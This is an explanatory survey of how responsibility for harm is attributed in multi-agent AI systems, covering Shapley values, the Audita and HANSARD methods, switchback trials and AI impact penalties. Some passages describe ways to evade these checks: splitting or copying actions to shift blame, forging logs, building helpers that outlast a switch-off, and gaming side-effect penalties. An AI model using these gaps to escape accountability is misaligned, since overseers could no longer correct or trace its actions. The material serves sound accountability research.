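Suppose ten controllers signal a valve to open, and the valve needs only three signals. An investigator removes each of the 967 possible groups of one to seven controllers, re-running the system each time, and the valve always opens. The correct report is "no cause found up to size 7", because removing any eight would have kept the valve shut. If the investigator instead concluded that the controllers were not responsible, that finding would depend on how many spare controllers the owner had installed.

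The cause may also be missing from the list of parts. In one version of Sharma's test, the investigator could change only the program's own decisions. That version attributed the failure to the program in all 365 planted cases where message faults were responsible, because it could not identify a message as the cause. Du and Chen similarly warn that their method cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel. They report a cause only if replay confirms it, so their usual error is to miss a cause rather than to report a part that wasn't responsible.

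A report on a failed search should give the largest group tested, the parts on the list, the number of re-runs and how closely an unaltered replay matched the original. It should also state whether the investigator tested every group or assumed the system was monotone. If removing the whole list at once stops the outcome, the list contains a responsible group, and either the search was too small or its assumptions were wrong.

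## Dividing responsibility among a group in numbers

Finding a responsible group doesn't show how much each member mattered. An insurer dividing a payout, or an engineer choosing what to repair first, may want a number for each part. Several formulas provide one, but they measure different things and give different results for the five-controller valve.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation, and researchers now apply it to harm. The parts are treated as joining one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever changes when it joins. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

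When all five controllers signal and the valve needs three, the third controller to join always opens it. Each controller comes third in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 24/120 = 1/5. The general formula for part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [h(S ∪ {i}) − h(S)],

where n is the number of parts, h(S) is the chance of harm when only the parts in group S act, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out part i. For controller 1, only the six groups of exactly two other controllers count. Each has a weight of 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30, which again gives 1/5. Taking the parts away in a random order produces the same values, because the same part is decisive when an order runs backwards.

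The valve's threshold affects the other measures but not this one:

| Signals needed when five controllers signal | Effect of removing one | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |

The effect of removing one controller shows whether repairing it alone would have prevented the injuries. The degree of responsibility shows how close that controller was to being decisive. The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so five identical controllers always get a fifth each. This is useful to an insurer who has already decided that the five owners must together pay the whole bill, but it doesn't show whether any of them could have prevented the accident.

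The average also includes combinations of parts that never occurred. Suppose again that controllers 1, 2 and 3 signal while controller 4 waits in reserve. If controller 4 is free to react, any three of the four can open the valve, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4, including controller 4, which never sent a signal. If the investigator keeps controller 4 silent, as it was on the day, the other three get 1/3 each and it gets nothing.

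*FunnelAudit* (2026) measures how often attribution scores identify a responsible control in recommender systems, where an item can reach a user by several routes. For incidents in which the system included an item, the control with the highest Shapley score was one of those responsible 96.01% to 100% of the time. For the Banzhaf index, which gives every combination of the other parts equal weight, the range was 86.79% to 100%. A high score is therefore a good guide to which part to test first, but it can still be wrong about a particular incident because some of the combinations in the average don't preserve what actually happened.

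Calculating exact Shapley values requires the result for every group of parts. Five parts form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 parts form more than a million. Investigators can sample random orders instead, but each order still takes many re-runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that avoids re-running the agents. It uses a language model to trace each scored piece of the final answer back through a single recorded run. It then works out which sets of agents supplied enough material for that piece and calculates Shapley values from those sets.

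On a three-agent system that answered medical questions, this method took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every group. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from testing every group, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But in more complicated systems, some agents that contributed little content still did a lot of damage when they failed. Dividing responsibility by who supplied the content can therefore miss an agent whose job was to catch mistakes.

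### Two cars on a snowy road

The Shapley value can also divide a risk. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that approach a junction on snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have left car 1 with a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and car 2 with a 0.6 chance.

| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
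|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

If car 1 is the first to choose not to brake, it raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6. If it is the second, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1. Its share is the average of these increases:

car 1: (0.48 + 0.80)/2 = 0.64

car 2: (0.08 + 0.40)/2 = 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and neither car is responsible for that. If both had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would be zero.

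Car 1 gets the larger share because braking would probably have worked for it. But if worn tyres had given car 1 the same 0.6 chance of failing to stop, each car's share would have been 0.32, so poor maintenance would have halved car 1's responsibility. The calculation holds the chance of stopping fixed and covers only the decision to brake. An investigator who thinks an owner should have replaced the tyres needs to include the decision not to replace them too.

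### The synergy residual

If car 1 alone had braked, the chance of a crash would have fallen by 0.8, and if car 2 alone had braked, it would have fallen by 0.4. These effects add up to 1.2, which is more than the 0.88 that both cars together could have prevented. With redundant controllers the mismatch runs the other way, since the single effects are all zero. Sardianos and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure, the synergy residual. Let v(S) be the reduction in the chance of harm when an investigator removes every part in S. Then

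synergy residual = (v(all) − sum of v for each part alone) / v(all).

| System | v(all) | Sum of single effects | Synergy residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve with five signals, three needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two cars on snow | 0.88 | 1.2 | −0.36 |
| Chain of five indispensable parts | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Three interchangeable parts and one indispensable part | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The valve's score of 1 means removing the whole group prevents the harm, but removing any one member has no effect. Sardianos and colleagues treat a high score as a positive finding. Someone suing the five owners could use it to answer the defence that no single controller made a difference. Spreading an act over more interchangeable parts lowers each part's single effect but raises the residual, so the responsibility does not disappear.

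The residual can miss redundancy, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose any one of three controllers can open a valve, but the valve also needs a power supply. Removing the power supply prevents the harm, while removing one controller does not. The single effects add up to 1, so the residual is 0 even though the controllers are fully redundant. Adding a second indispensable part, such as a network connection, would lower the residual to −1. If removing everything prevents the harm, and each single removal either prevents it completely or has no effect, the residual is 1 minus the number of parts whose removal alone prevents it. Nearly every system has something indispensable, so the residual depends heavily on what the investigator lists as a part.

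One solution is to leave the power on and calculate the residual for the controllers alone, which gives 1. Another is to subtract each part's single effect from its Shapley value. Sardianos and colleagues note that the differences add up to the residual multiplied by v(all). The power supply has a Shapley value of 3/4 and a single effect of 1, a difference of −1/4. Each of the three controllers has a Shapley value of 1/12 and a single effect of 0, a difference of +1/12. These differences cancel in the total but are easy to see when listed part by part.

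Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed systems or worked out what score should cause concern. The residual also can't be used to distinguish laundering from ordinary redundancy, since the valve scores 1 whether its designer wanted to keep a plant running or to avoid blame.

This matters most for a live version of the measure that Sardianos and colleagues propose. It would raise an alarm before a consequential action if several interchangeable agents were involved and no single one carried all the influence behind the action. They expect a badly chosen threshold would either flood operators with alarms or never trigger one.

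### Splitting and merging parts

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed list of parts. But someone who controls several parts can change the numbers by dividing the same act differently, so an investigator needs to know how this affects each measure.

Suppose A and B each send a command that is enough to open a valve. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now suppose A's command consists of n pieces and the valve needs all of them. In a random order, A's pieces open the valve only if B's command comes last, which has probability 1/(n + 1). A's total therefore falls to 1/(n + 1), and B's share rises to n/(n + 1). With nine pieces, A gets 1/10 and B gets 9/10, although A has done no less than before.

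Copies have the opposite effect. If A sends nine commands and any one of them is enough, B's command opens the valve only when it comes first, so B's share falls to 1/10.

Du and Chen use a different measure in Audita, their system for investigating groups of AI agents. It grades each minimal cause as

1 / (number of parts in the cause + number of parts in the witness set),

and gives each principal the strongest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. When A's command is in nine pieces, removing B's command and any one of those pieces keeps the valve shut. That cause has two parts, so A's grade stays at 1/2. Du and Chen prove that splitting a command into pieces in this way never changes the grade. But with nine copies, the investigator has to remove ten commands to keep the valve shut, and the same formula gives both A and B only 1/10.

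| How A sends its command | A's Shapley total | B's Shapley value | Strongest-cause grade of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one part | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| As nine pieces, all needed | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| As nine copies, any one enough | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Parts that do nothing don't affect any of these numbers. When Du and Chen flooded their logs with an innocent agent's inert commands, no method they compared assigned that agent more responsibility.

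Merging all of A's parts before calculating anything solves both problems. A and B then get 1/2 each in every row, under either measure. However, the investigator has to know which parts serve the same principal, and a mistake changes everyone's share. The original valve shows how much depends on who owns the five controllers:

| Owners | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Five separate owners | 1/5 each |
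| One owner has controllers 1 and 2 | 1/2 for that owner, 1/6 for each of the others |
| One owner has 1 and 2, another has 3 and 4 | 1/3 for each of the three owners |
| One owner has 1, 2 and 3 | 1 for that owner, 0 for the others |

In the third row, any two of the three owners can open the valve together, so the owner of controller 5 has the same share as the owners with two controllers each. If the investigator doesn't discover that controllers 3 and 4 have the same owner, the owner of controllers 1 and 2 gets a share of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

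Payment records, login data and other evidence that links accounts can support a merger. Audita attributes messages by the key that signed them, so one person with several keys would look like several principals unless other evidence connected the keys. Shared ownership may not be enough to justify a merger. If one employee used a controller without the company's knowledge, merging it with the company's other controllers would group it by who owned it rather than by who it was acting for. Sardianos and colleagues therefore trace who each agent was acting for, and consider what that principal could have foreseen and who could have intervened.

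### Planning a second attempt

An agent can also lower its grade by having a backup plan. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin with two chances to poison someone's water. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second because the water is already poisoned, and the victim dies.

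If the assassin had planned only one attempt, the first poisoning would have been decisive and the assassin's Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility would have been 1. But this assassin would have tried again, so an investigator has to make two changes to save the victim, removing the first poisoning and holding the second action at "do not poison". This lowers the degree of responsibility to 1/2. A plan with ten opportunities would lower it to 1/10, so a more determined assassin gets a lower degree of responsibility.

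Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting the agent's own actions among the other changes. For each cause and its witness set, they calculate

m / (number of actions in the cause + number in the witness set − w),

where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and w is the number in the witness set. The assassin has one action in each, so the result is 1/(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and it stays at 1 however many further attempts the assassin planned. An agent's degree of responsibility is then a weighted average of these results over all the causes.

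This measure also handles the split command, keeping A's degree at 1/2 when the command is in nine pieces. With nine copies, A's degree is 9/10 because all nine of its actions belong to the single cause, but B's still falls to 1/10. So A can no longer reduce its own degree by sending copies, but it can reduce B's.

The investigator must also choose the weights. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested several on a card game between two teams. In one drawn game, most of the responsibility shifted from one teammate to the other as the weights reflected more information. The method also requires the investigator to know every agent's policy, including what that agent would have done in situations that never arose. In the assassin example, the investigator would need evidence of the plan to try again.

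### Blame for better conduct

A good measure of blame should not penalise an agent for behaving better, but Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) prove in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that the Shapley value can do this when it is used to divide the blame for a group's poor results.

For example, suppose two robots can earn 10 points by moving a large crate together. Robot 2 never turns up. If robot 1 waits by the crate, the pair earns nothing, and if it moves a small box alone, they earn 1 point. Robot 1's blame is the improvement from switching it to its best behavior, averaged over the case where robot 1 is switched first and the case where robot 2 is.

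| Robot 1's conduct | Improvement if robot 1 switches first | Improvement if robot 1 switches second | Robot 1's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits by the crate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moves the small box | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Moving the box improves the result but makes robot 1's blame nine times larger. This is because robot 2 could have rescued the situation if robot 1 had been waiting, but not while robot 1 was busy with the box.

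The Banzhaf index has a different fault, in that the members' indices can add up to more than the whole of the harm. In the valve case, each controller is decisive in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four, so each has an index of 3/8, and the five indices add up to 15/8. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another method that avoids both faults but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

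They also suggest that when the investigator is unsure how an agent behaved, this uncertainty should never increase the agent's blame. They follow the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their experiments, methods that assigned more of the total blame were usually less robust to this uncertainty.

### Audita's accuracy

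Du and Chen compared Audita with other methods in two experiments. In the first, a team of language models worked on school-level maths problems. A planner set out the work, three solvers attempted it, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted some faults and re-ran the failures to confirm what had caused them.

The second experiment used CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated accidents involving several robots. Du and Chen modelled its causal structures on 42 public records of robot accidents. In the redundancy cases, either of two commands was enough to cause the accident. In the "inert twin" cases, the record looked identical, but a safety lock had stopped one of the commands from having any effect. In the omission cases, an agent failed to send a stop command.

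Responsibility error adds up the differences between the grades a method reports and the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Maths team | Redundancy | Inert twin | Omission | Average of five CulpaBench structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.367 |
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
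| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.452 |

A version of Audita without access to the correct answers to the maths problems had a slightly lower error on them, 0.159. Audita assigned no blame in any of 300 simulated accidents that had no culprit. Language models named someone every time, even though one prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

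Much of Audita's advantage comes from information about duties. Audita assigns blame to an agent only if the agent helped cause the outcome and also broke a registered rule, such as the aggregator's duty to combine its inputs in a specified way. In 138 of the 145 maths failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. Without information about duties, Audita did no better on the maths team than changing one step at a time, and did worse than the Shapley value. The Shapley calculation used no information about duties, so the comparison doesn't show how well the Shapley value would divide responsibility among agents already known to have broken a rule.

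Culpability also depends on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Two investigators could therefore agree about what caused an accident and still blame different agents.

A more basic reservation is that the true grades come from the same kind of calculation that Audita uses. Du and Chen define them with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, adjusted for duties. An error of zero shows that Audita calculates this quantity correctly, but not that it is the right quantity. Under the same definition, the correct grade for each of the valve's five controllers would be 1/3 if all five had broken a duty. A perfectly calculated Shapley value of 1/5 each would then have an error of 5 × (1/3 − 1/5) = 2/3, because it measures a different quantity.

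Researchers disagree about whether this grade fits the 2015 definition of cause, which Audita uses. Sardianos and colleagues reject the combination because the grade counts changes that the definition doesn't allow. Du and Chen instead count the parts in the cause itself, which gives the valve 1/3, the same as the original grade.

The results on the maths team also vary with the model. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value had a lower error (0.041) than Audita (0.111). Exact calculation also becomes slow as the number of interacting candidates grows. Audita took 0.92 seconds with eight candidates and 62.1 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each one added. At that rate, 24 candidates would take about 18 hours.

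### Formal measures and human judgment

Formal measures of responsibility can also be compared with people's own judgments, which may be a more independent standard. Sardianos and colleagues cite an August 2026 study that did this, *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* by Saxena and colleagues. No measure consistently matched how people assigned responsibility.

One likely reason is that people consider more than causation. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues tested a model of how people judge members of a political committee after a vote. In the model, a member's responsibility depends partly on the causal role of their vote and partly on what observers infer from it about their character. In an 11–0 vote, every member has the same degree of responsibility and the same Shapley value, but an observer might still blame a member who voted against their own stated principles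 more than one who voted as everyone expected.

Other experiments have found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, especially those who know they can. In the valve example, if one owner's decision to signal had persuaded the other four to signal, a calculation that includes only the five signals would still give that owner 1/5, like everyone else.

People can be inconsistent or blame someone they dislike, so a mismatch with human judgment doesn't prove a formula wrong. But because of the mismatch, an investigator can't assume a court would divide responsibility as the formula does. Sardianos and colleagues would therefore report the measures and their supporting evidence without giving a verdict, and Du and Chen describe Audita's grades as an input to human and legal judgment.

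## Comparing the world with and without the whole system

Every formula for dividing responsibility starts from a list of parts, and the investigator's list may be incomplete. A cruder test, which requires no list, is to switch the whole system off and see whether harm becomes rarer. With all five controllers off, the valve stays shut whether opening it takes three signals, an odd number of signals or three shares of a code. The test also covers channels nobody has thought of, as long as the switch stops everything the system does.

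### A randomised on-and-off trial

Suppose an AI system runs a plant, and an investigator suspects that it makes harmful releases more common. The investigator divides time into periods, tosses a coin before each one to decide whether the system will be on, and counts the periods with a release. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. If the true rates are 12% with the system on and 8% with it off, each condition needs

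n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880 periods.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power). With one-day periods, the trial takes nearly five years. Telling 12% from 10% would take about 3,840 periods in each condition.

A typical result would be 106 periods with a release while the system was on and 70 while it was off. Because a coin set the schedule, bad weather and busy seasons should affect both conditions about equally, so the difference is good evidence that the system as a whole causes harm. If the measured rates are accurate, at least a third of the releases in the "on" periods would not have happened without the system. But the trial doesn't show how the system caused the extra releases, which releases were extra, or whether anyone intended them. The result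 could look the same if one controller misread a gauge, if 400 controllers each made a release slightly more likely, or if the system misled the operators.

The trial also has a drawback, since about 35 of those releases happen only because the system keeps running. An investigator who already has strong evidence of harm should switch the system off instead of running the trial.

If a company's plants affect one another, switching off half the controllers, or the system in half the plants, won't remove the system's effects from the plants that no longer have it. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, describe switching everything together as a robust way around this problem.

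A trial can have little statistical power even when its log is long. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that these experiments can produce many observations from few independent assignments. For example, an investigator who runs the system for three months out of six has more than 4,000 hourly readings, but could have chosen only 20 different schedules. If the system had no effect, a randomly chosen schedule would still put the three "on" months in the three worst months one time in 20.

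### Effects that outlast the switch-off

Operators may keep following the system's advice after it is switched off. Suppose the release rate stays at 12% for two days after each switch-off, then falls to 8%. If the investigator tosses a coin every day to decide whether the system is on, about three quarters of the "off" days fall within two days after an "on" day. The average rate on "off" days is then 11%, and detecting the difference of one percentage point takes about 16,000 days in each condition.

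The investigator can recover the full difference by using longer blocks, tossing a coin for each ten-day block and ignoring its first two days. Each condition needs about 110 blocks to provide its 880 usable days, or more if releases on neighbouring days tend to occur together.

Hu and Wager analysed systems in which the effects of past conditions fade at a steady rate. With an ordinary on-and-off design, halving the error took about eight times as long, rather than the four times needed without lingering effects. Ignoring data from the start of each block avoided most of that extra time. The investigator still has to know how long effects last, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of trials to find out.

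Switching the system off for a week doesn't undo lasting effects, such as a ten-year contract it persuaded the company to sign. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against switchback designs when lingering effects are large, when switching is expensive or when the system changes quickly.

Effects can also begin before the switch if the staff know the schedule or the system has access to it. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* includes a separate test for such anticipation. Keeping the schedule secret makes anticipation less likely.

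### Which absence to compare with

Suppose the plant dismissed its operators when it installed the system. Releases now occur in 12% of periods. With the system off and nobody trained to replace it, they would occur in 20%. If the company had never installed the system, the operators would still be there and the rate would be 5%. A trial that switches the system on and off would therefore make it look protective, even though releases are more common than they would have been without it. Estimating the 5% rate requires similar plants without the system, preferably from a study that assigned the system to plants at random.

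AI safety researchers worked on this choice of baseline while looking for ways to limit what a powerful AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts against it. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that world possible, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. R then compares what the AI would expect of the future if the signal got through with what it would expect if the signal didn't.

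*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines for a side-effect penalty by training simple agents in small grid worlds. One world had a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry person. When the penalty compared the present with the starting state, agents penalised for closing off possibilities took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. An investigator makes a related mistake by comparing a plant today with the same plant on the day the system was installed, and so blaming the system for pipes that would have aged anyway.

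Comparing with a world where the agent had done nothing from the start removed that problem but caused another. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

The stepwise baseline asks what would have happened if the agent had been idle only for its latest step. It avoids both faults but can miss delayed harm. Putting a vase on the belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare simulated futures, called rollouts, in which the agent stays idle after that step.

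A difficulty remains when doing nothing is itself dangerous. In one published example, an agent is driving along a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the penalty ignores coffee that the agent spills in the car. The plant without operators is similar. If every pause would cause a disaster, comparing each action with a pause makes almost anything the system does look harmless.

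### Helpers that carry on alone

A system may have started programs that keep running after it is switched off. If one of these programs causes all the extra releases, the release rate is 12% in both conditions and the trial shows no difference. A null result is therefore evidence only about what the switch stopped. Comparing the plant with similar plants that never had the system could still reveal the harm.

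Impact penalties have the same weakness. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalise changes in what an agent could achieve:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could pursue an auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. An action that greatly increases the agent's power should change many of these values. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals produced cautious but effective behaviour in grid worlds.

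The objection is that the penalty measures only the agent's own abilities. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to enter a control room. If the agent walks towards the room, the penalty rises. If the agent stays put and builds a helper that can enter the room but won't do so on the agent's orders, the agent's ability to get someone into the room doesn't change. The penalty may stay near zero although the helper is now powerful.

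Rollouts are a partial answer because they include what the helper does while the agent is idle. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline once the helper exists. From then on, the agent still has to avoid gaining the power to do certain things, but the helper only has to avoid doing them.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead requires every new agent to inherit its maker's safety goals, including a version of Turner's penalty. This works only while those goals stay intact. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever break the rules, because such a procedure could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so an investigator who finds a helper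 still running could certify its behaviour over a fixed period, but not for ever.

These penalties are difficult to apply outside grid worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that existing measures need to observe the state of the environment, which is often impossible for advanced agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents through evaluations, such as one that replaces real tools with a language model imitating them. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to such agents, using scores from weaker overseer models in place of auxiliary goals.

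### People and rivals who fill the gap

Suppose night staff take over whenever the system is off and cause releases in 11% of periods. The trial correctly shows that removing the system would prevent few releases, but the system may still have caused many. This is another case of preemption, with the staff as the backup cause.

The replay method of Sardianos and colleagues also lets every agent outside the removed group react. The researchers separately report how many agents they had to hold inactive to stop the others from compensating. An investigator in a working plant can't hold a night shift inactive, but can record who acted during the "off" periods and whether they did the work the system used to do.

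People may also respond to the trial itself. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if their AI failed to start, its designers would probably just try again. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is on. Any difference between the two worlds then comes from its decisions, not from people's knowledge that it exists. Medical trials use placebos for a similar reason. Hiding whether the system is on is hard when operators talk to it every day, but the investigator can still hide the schedule from whoever classifies the releases.

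### Small differences that grow

Removing a system changes many small details, and some of those changes have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The AI's choice is a cause of her win under the removal test, but they don't count it as a large impact because many other trivial events could have swung the vote.

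They therefore compare probabilities instead of single histories. They describe each possible world by millions or billions of broad measurements, such as air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and set

R = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|,

where V is one complete set of values and the maximum runs over all such sets. The breakfast scarcely affects R if the AI couldn't predict what it would do to the vote. If the AI knew that apricots would elect Alice, the probabilities would differ and the same breakfast would count. An on-and-off trial also compares rates, so accidents of this kind tend to average out. A single replay without the system doesn't have that protection.

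Small impacts can also combine across systems. In another of their examples, one AI supplies the horizontal aim for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid, and another supplies the vertical aim. Each AI calculates its impact as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss. Both therefore score as low-impact, even though together they deflect the asteroid. To detect their combined impact, an investigator has to compare the world with both AIs to the world with neither.

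### Testing whether behaviour follows its consequences

Even a successful trial can't distinguish five badly designed safety controllers from five parts that someone has set up to cause a spill. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that might. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

The simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it intended 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter starts usually putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it goes left instead. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it doesn't change when the pipe gets wider.

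Suppose each of the five safety controllers protects a different pipe, and opening the valve relieves the pressure in all five pipes. The investigator builds a simulation, reverses the consequences of opening the valve one at a time, and lets the controllers relearn.

| Change in the simulation | Five independent safety controllers | Five parts directed towards a spill |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the valve raises the pressure in pipe 1 | Controller 1 stops signalling | No change |
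| The valve spills when shut and drains safely when open | No change | All five stop signalling |

Redundancy could hide these reactions, because a controller has nothing to adapt to if its signal never affects the valve. But Kenton and colleagues' procedure holds every variable fixed except the two under study, and repeats the test for every setting of the fixed variables. In some of those settings, exactly two other controllers are signalling, so the signal from the controller under test determines what the valve does.

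The procedure can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. The investigator breaks the link between the valve and the spill, then changes how signals move the valve. If the parts no longer adapt to that change, the valve was only a means of affecting the spill.

A common goal doesn't establish that the parts have a common principal. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a human and a robot have the same goal, and the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. It could also merge five honest controllers that all protect one pipe. Determining whether anyone coordinated them would still require ownership and communication records.

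Controllers with fixed rules don't adapt, so the procedure finds no agents among them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat, which would behave the same way if its heater began to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. For fixed controllers, the investigator would need to find out whether the people or software that set the rules would have chosen different ones if they had known the controllers' actions would have different effects.

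*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test for depending on an arbitrary choice about how to draw the model. The test can find an agent in one version of a model and none in another that is essentially the same. The paper also objects to the yes-or-no verdict and proposes a continuous score based on how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. Such a score would suit parts that pursue a spill only weakly or some of the time.

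All of this requires far more access than an on-and-off trial. The investigator needs working copies of the parts, control over the consequences of their actions, and enough time for the parts, or whoever updates them, to learn about each change. A log of the accident can't replace any of these because it records behaviour under only one set of consequences.

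## Records and liability rules when no single cause can be shown

Replay requires the original messages, linking accounts requires login data, and treating several parts as one requires evidence of who controls them. The system under investigation often produces these records. Suppose the company that runs the five controllers also keeps their log. If all five signalled, the company could delete two of the signals to make each of the other three controllers look decisive. If only three signalled, it could add two false signals to make every controller look irrelevant.

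Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD to address this problem. Besides outside attackers and agents that expect an investigation, they consider a colluding recorder, which controls part of the logging system and can omit, reorder or invent entries.

### Witnesses outside the agents

HANSARD places recording programs, called witnesses, at five points that an agent has to pass through to act: calling a model, calling a tool, sending a message to another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. The witnesses are not agents, and nothing in the material they record can instruct them. They sign their entries with keys kept in a protected part of the computer.

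Each witness numbers the entries on a channel and chains them with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if anyone alters the text, and each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Suppose a witness records entries 41, 42 and 43, and someone deletes entry 42. The jump from 41 to 43 reveals the deletion. Renumbering the later entries would close the gap, but their hashes would no longer match the ones the witness had already published. An ordinary tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered the entries it contains, but not that it contains every entry. With numbering, it can also prove that no entries are missing from the channels that have a witness.

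Someone who controls the witness could stop it from recording an event, which would leave no gap. HANSARD therefore compares the records of different organisations. If the plant's log shows no call to an AI model at noon but the model provider's log does, at least one log is wrong. Sardianos and colleagues concede that no design can defeat a colluding recorder within a single organisation. Each organisation would publish only its hashes and disclose the contents under legal process, so a court could authenticate a log without making the company's model public.

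HANSARD builds a causal graph from entries as they arrive. Its points include principals, agents, model calls, messages and pieces of text, and its arrows show relations such as "delegated", "read" and "wrote". A chain of "acted on behalf of" arrows leads from each agent back to a principal. The witness labels every piece of text with its source on arrival, and nobody can change the label later. The graph also stores agents' explanations of their own behaviour but gives them no causal arrows, because such explanations are poor evidence of what an agent responded to.

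A graph of every possible link would be unusable, since any word in a shared context might have influenced every later action. HANSARD first discards unlikely links by comparing the wording of texts and, where investigators can access the model's internals, by checking which text the model attended to. These checks only help decide which links to test. A link counts as evidence once replay without the suspected source changes the result.

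Some checks work while the system is running. A gap in the numbering raises an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives. The system also raises an alarm when an agent saves material from an untrusted source to memory without a recorded check, since other agents may later treat it as reliable. The system can then quarantine that material, or hold a risky action until a person approves it.

### Evidence tiers

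HANSARD limits what an investigator may claim to what the evidence can support.

| Tier | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis to investigate |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1 plus replay, with the uncertainty and the limits of the search stated | What caused the harm |
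| E3 | E2 plus agreement from independent witnesses in separate organisations | Which principal was behind it |

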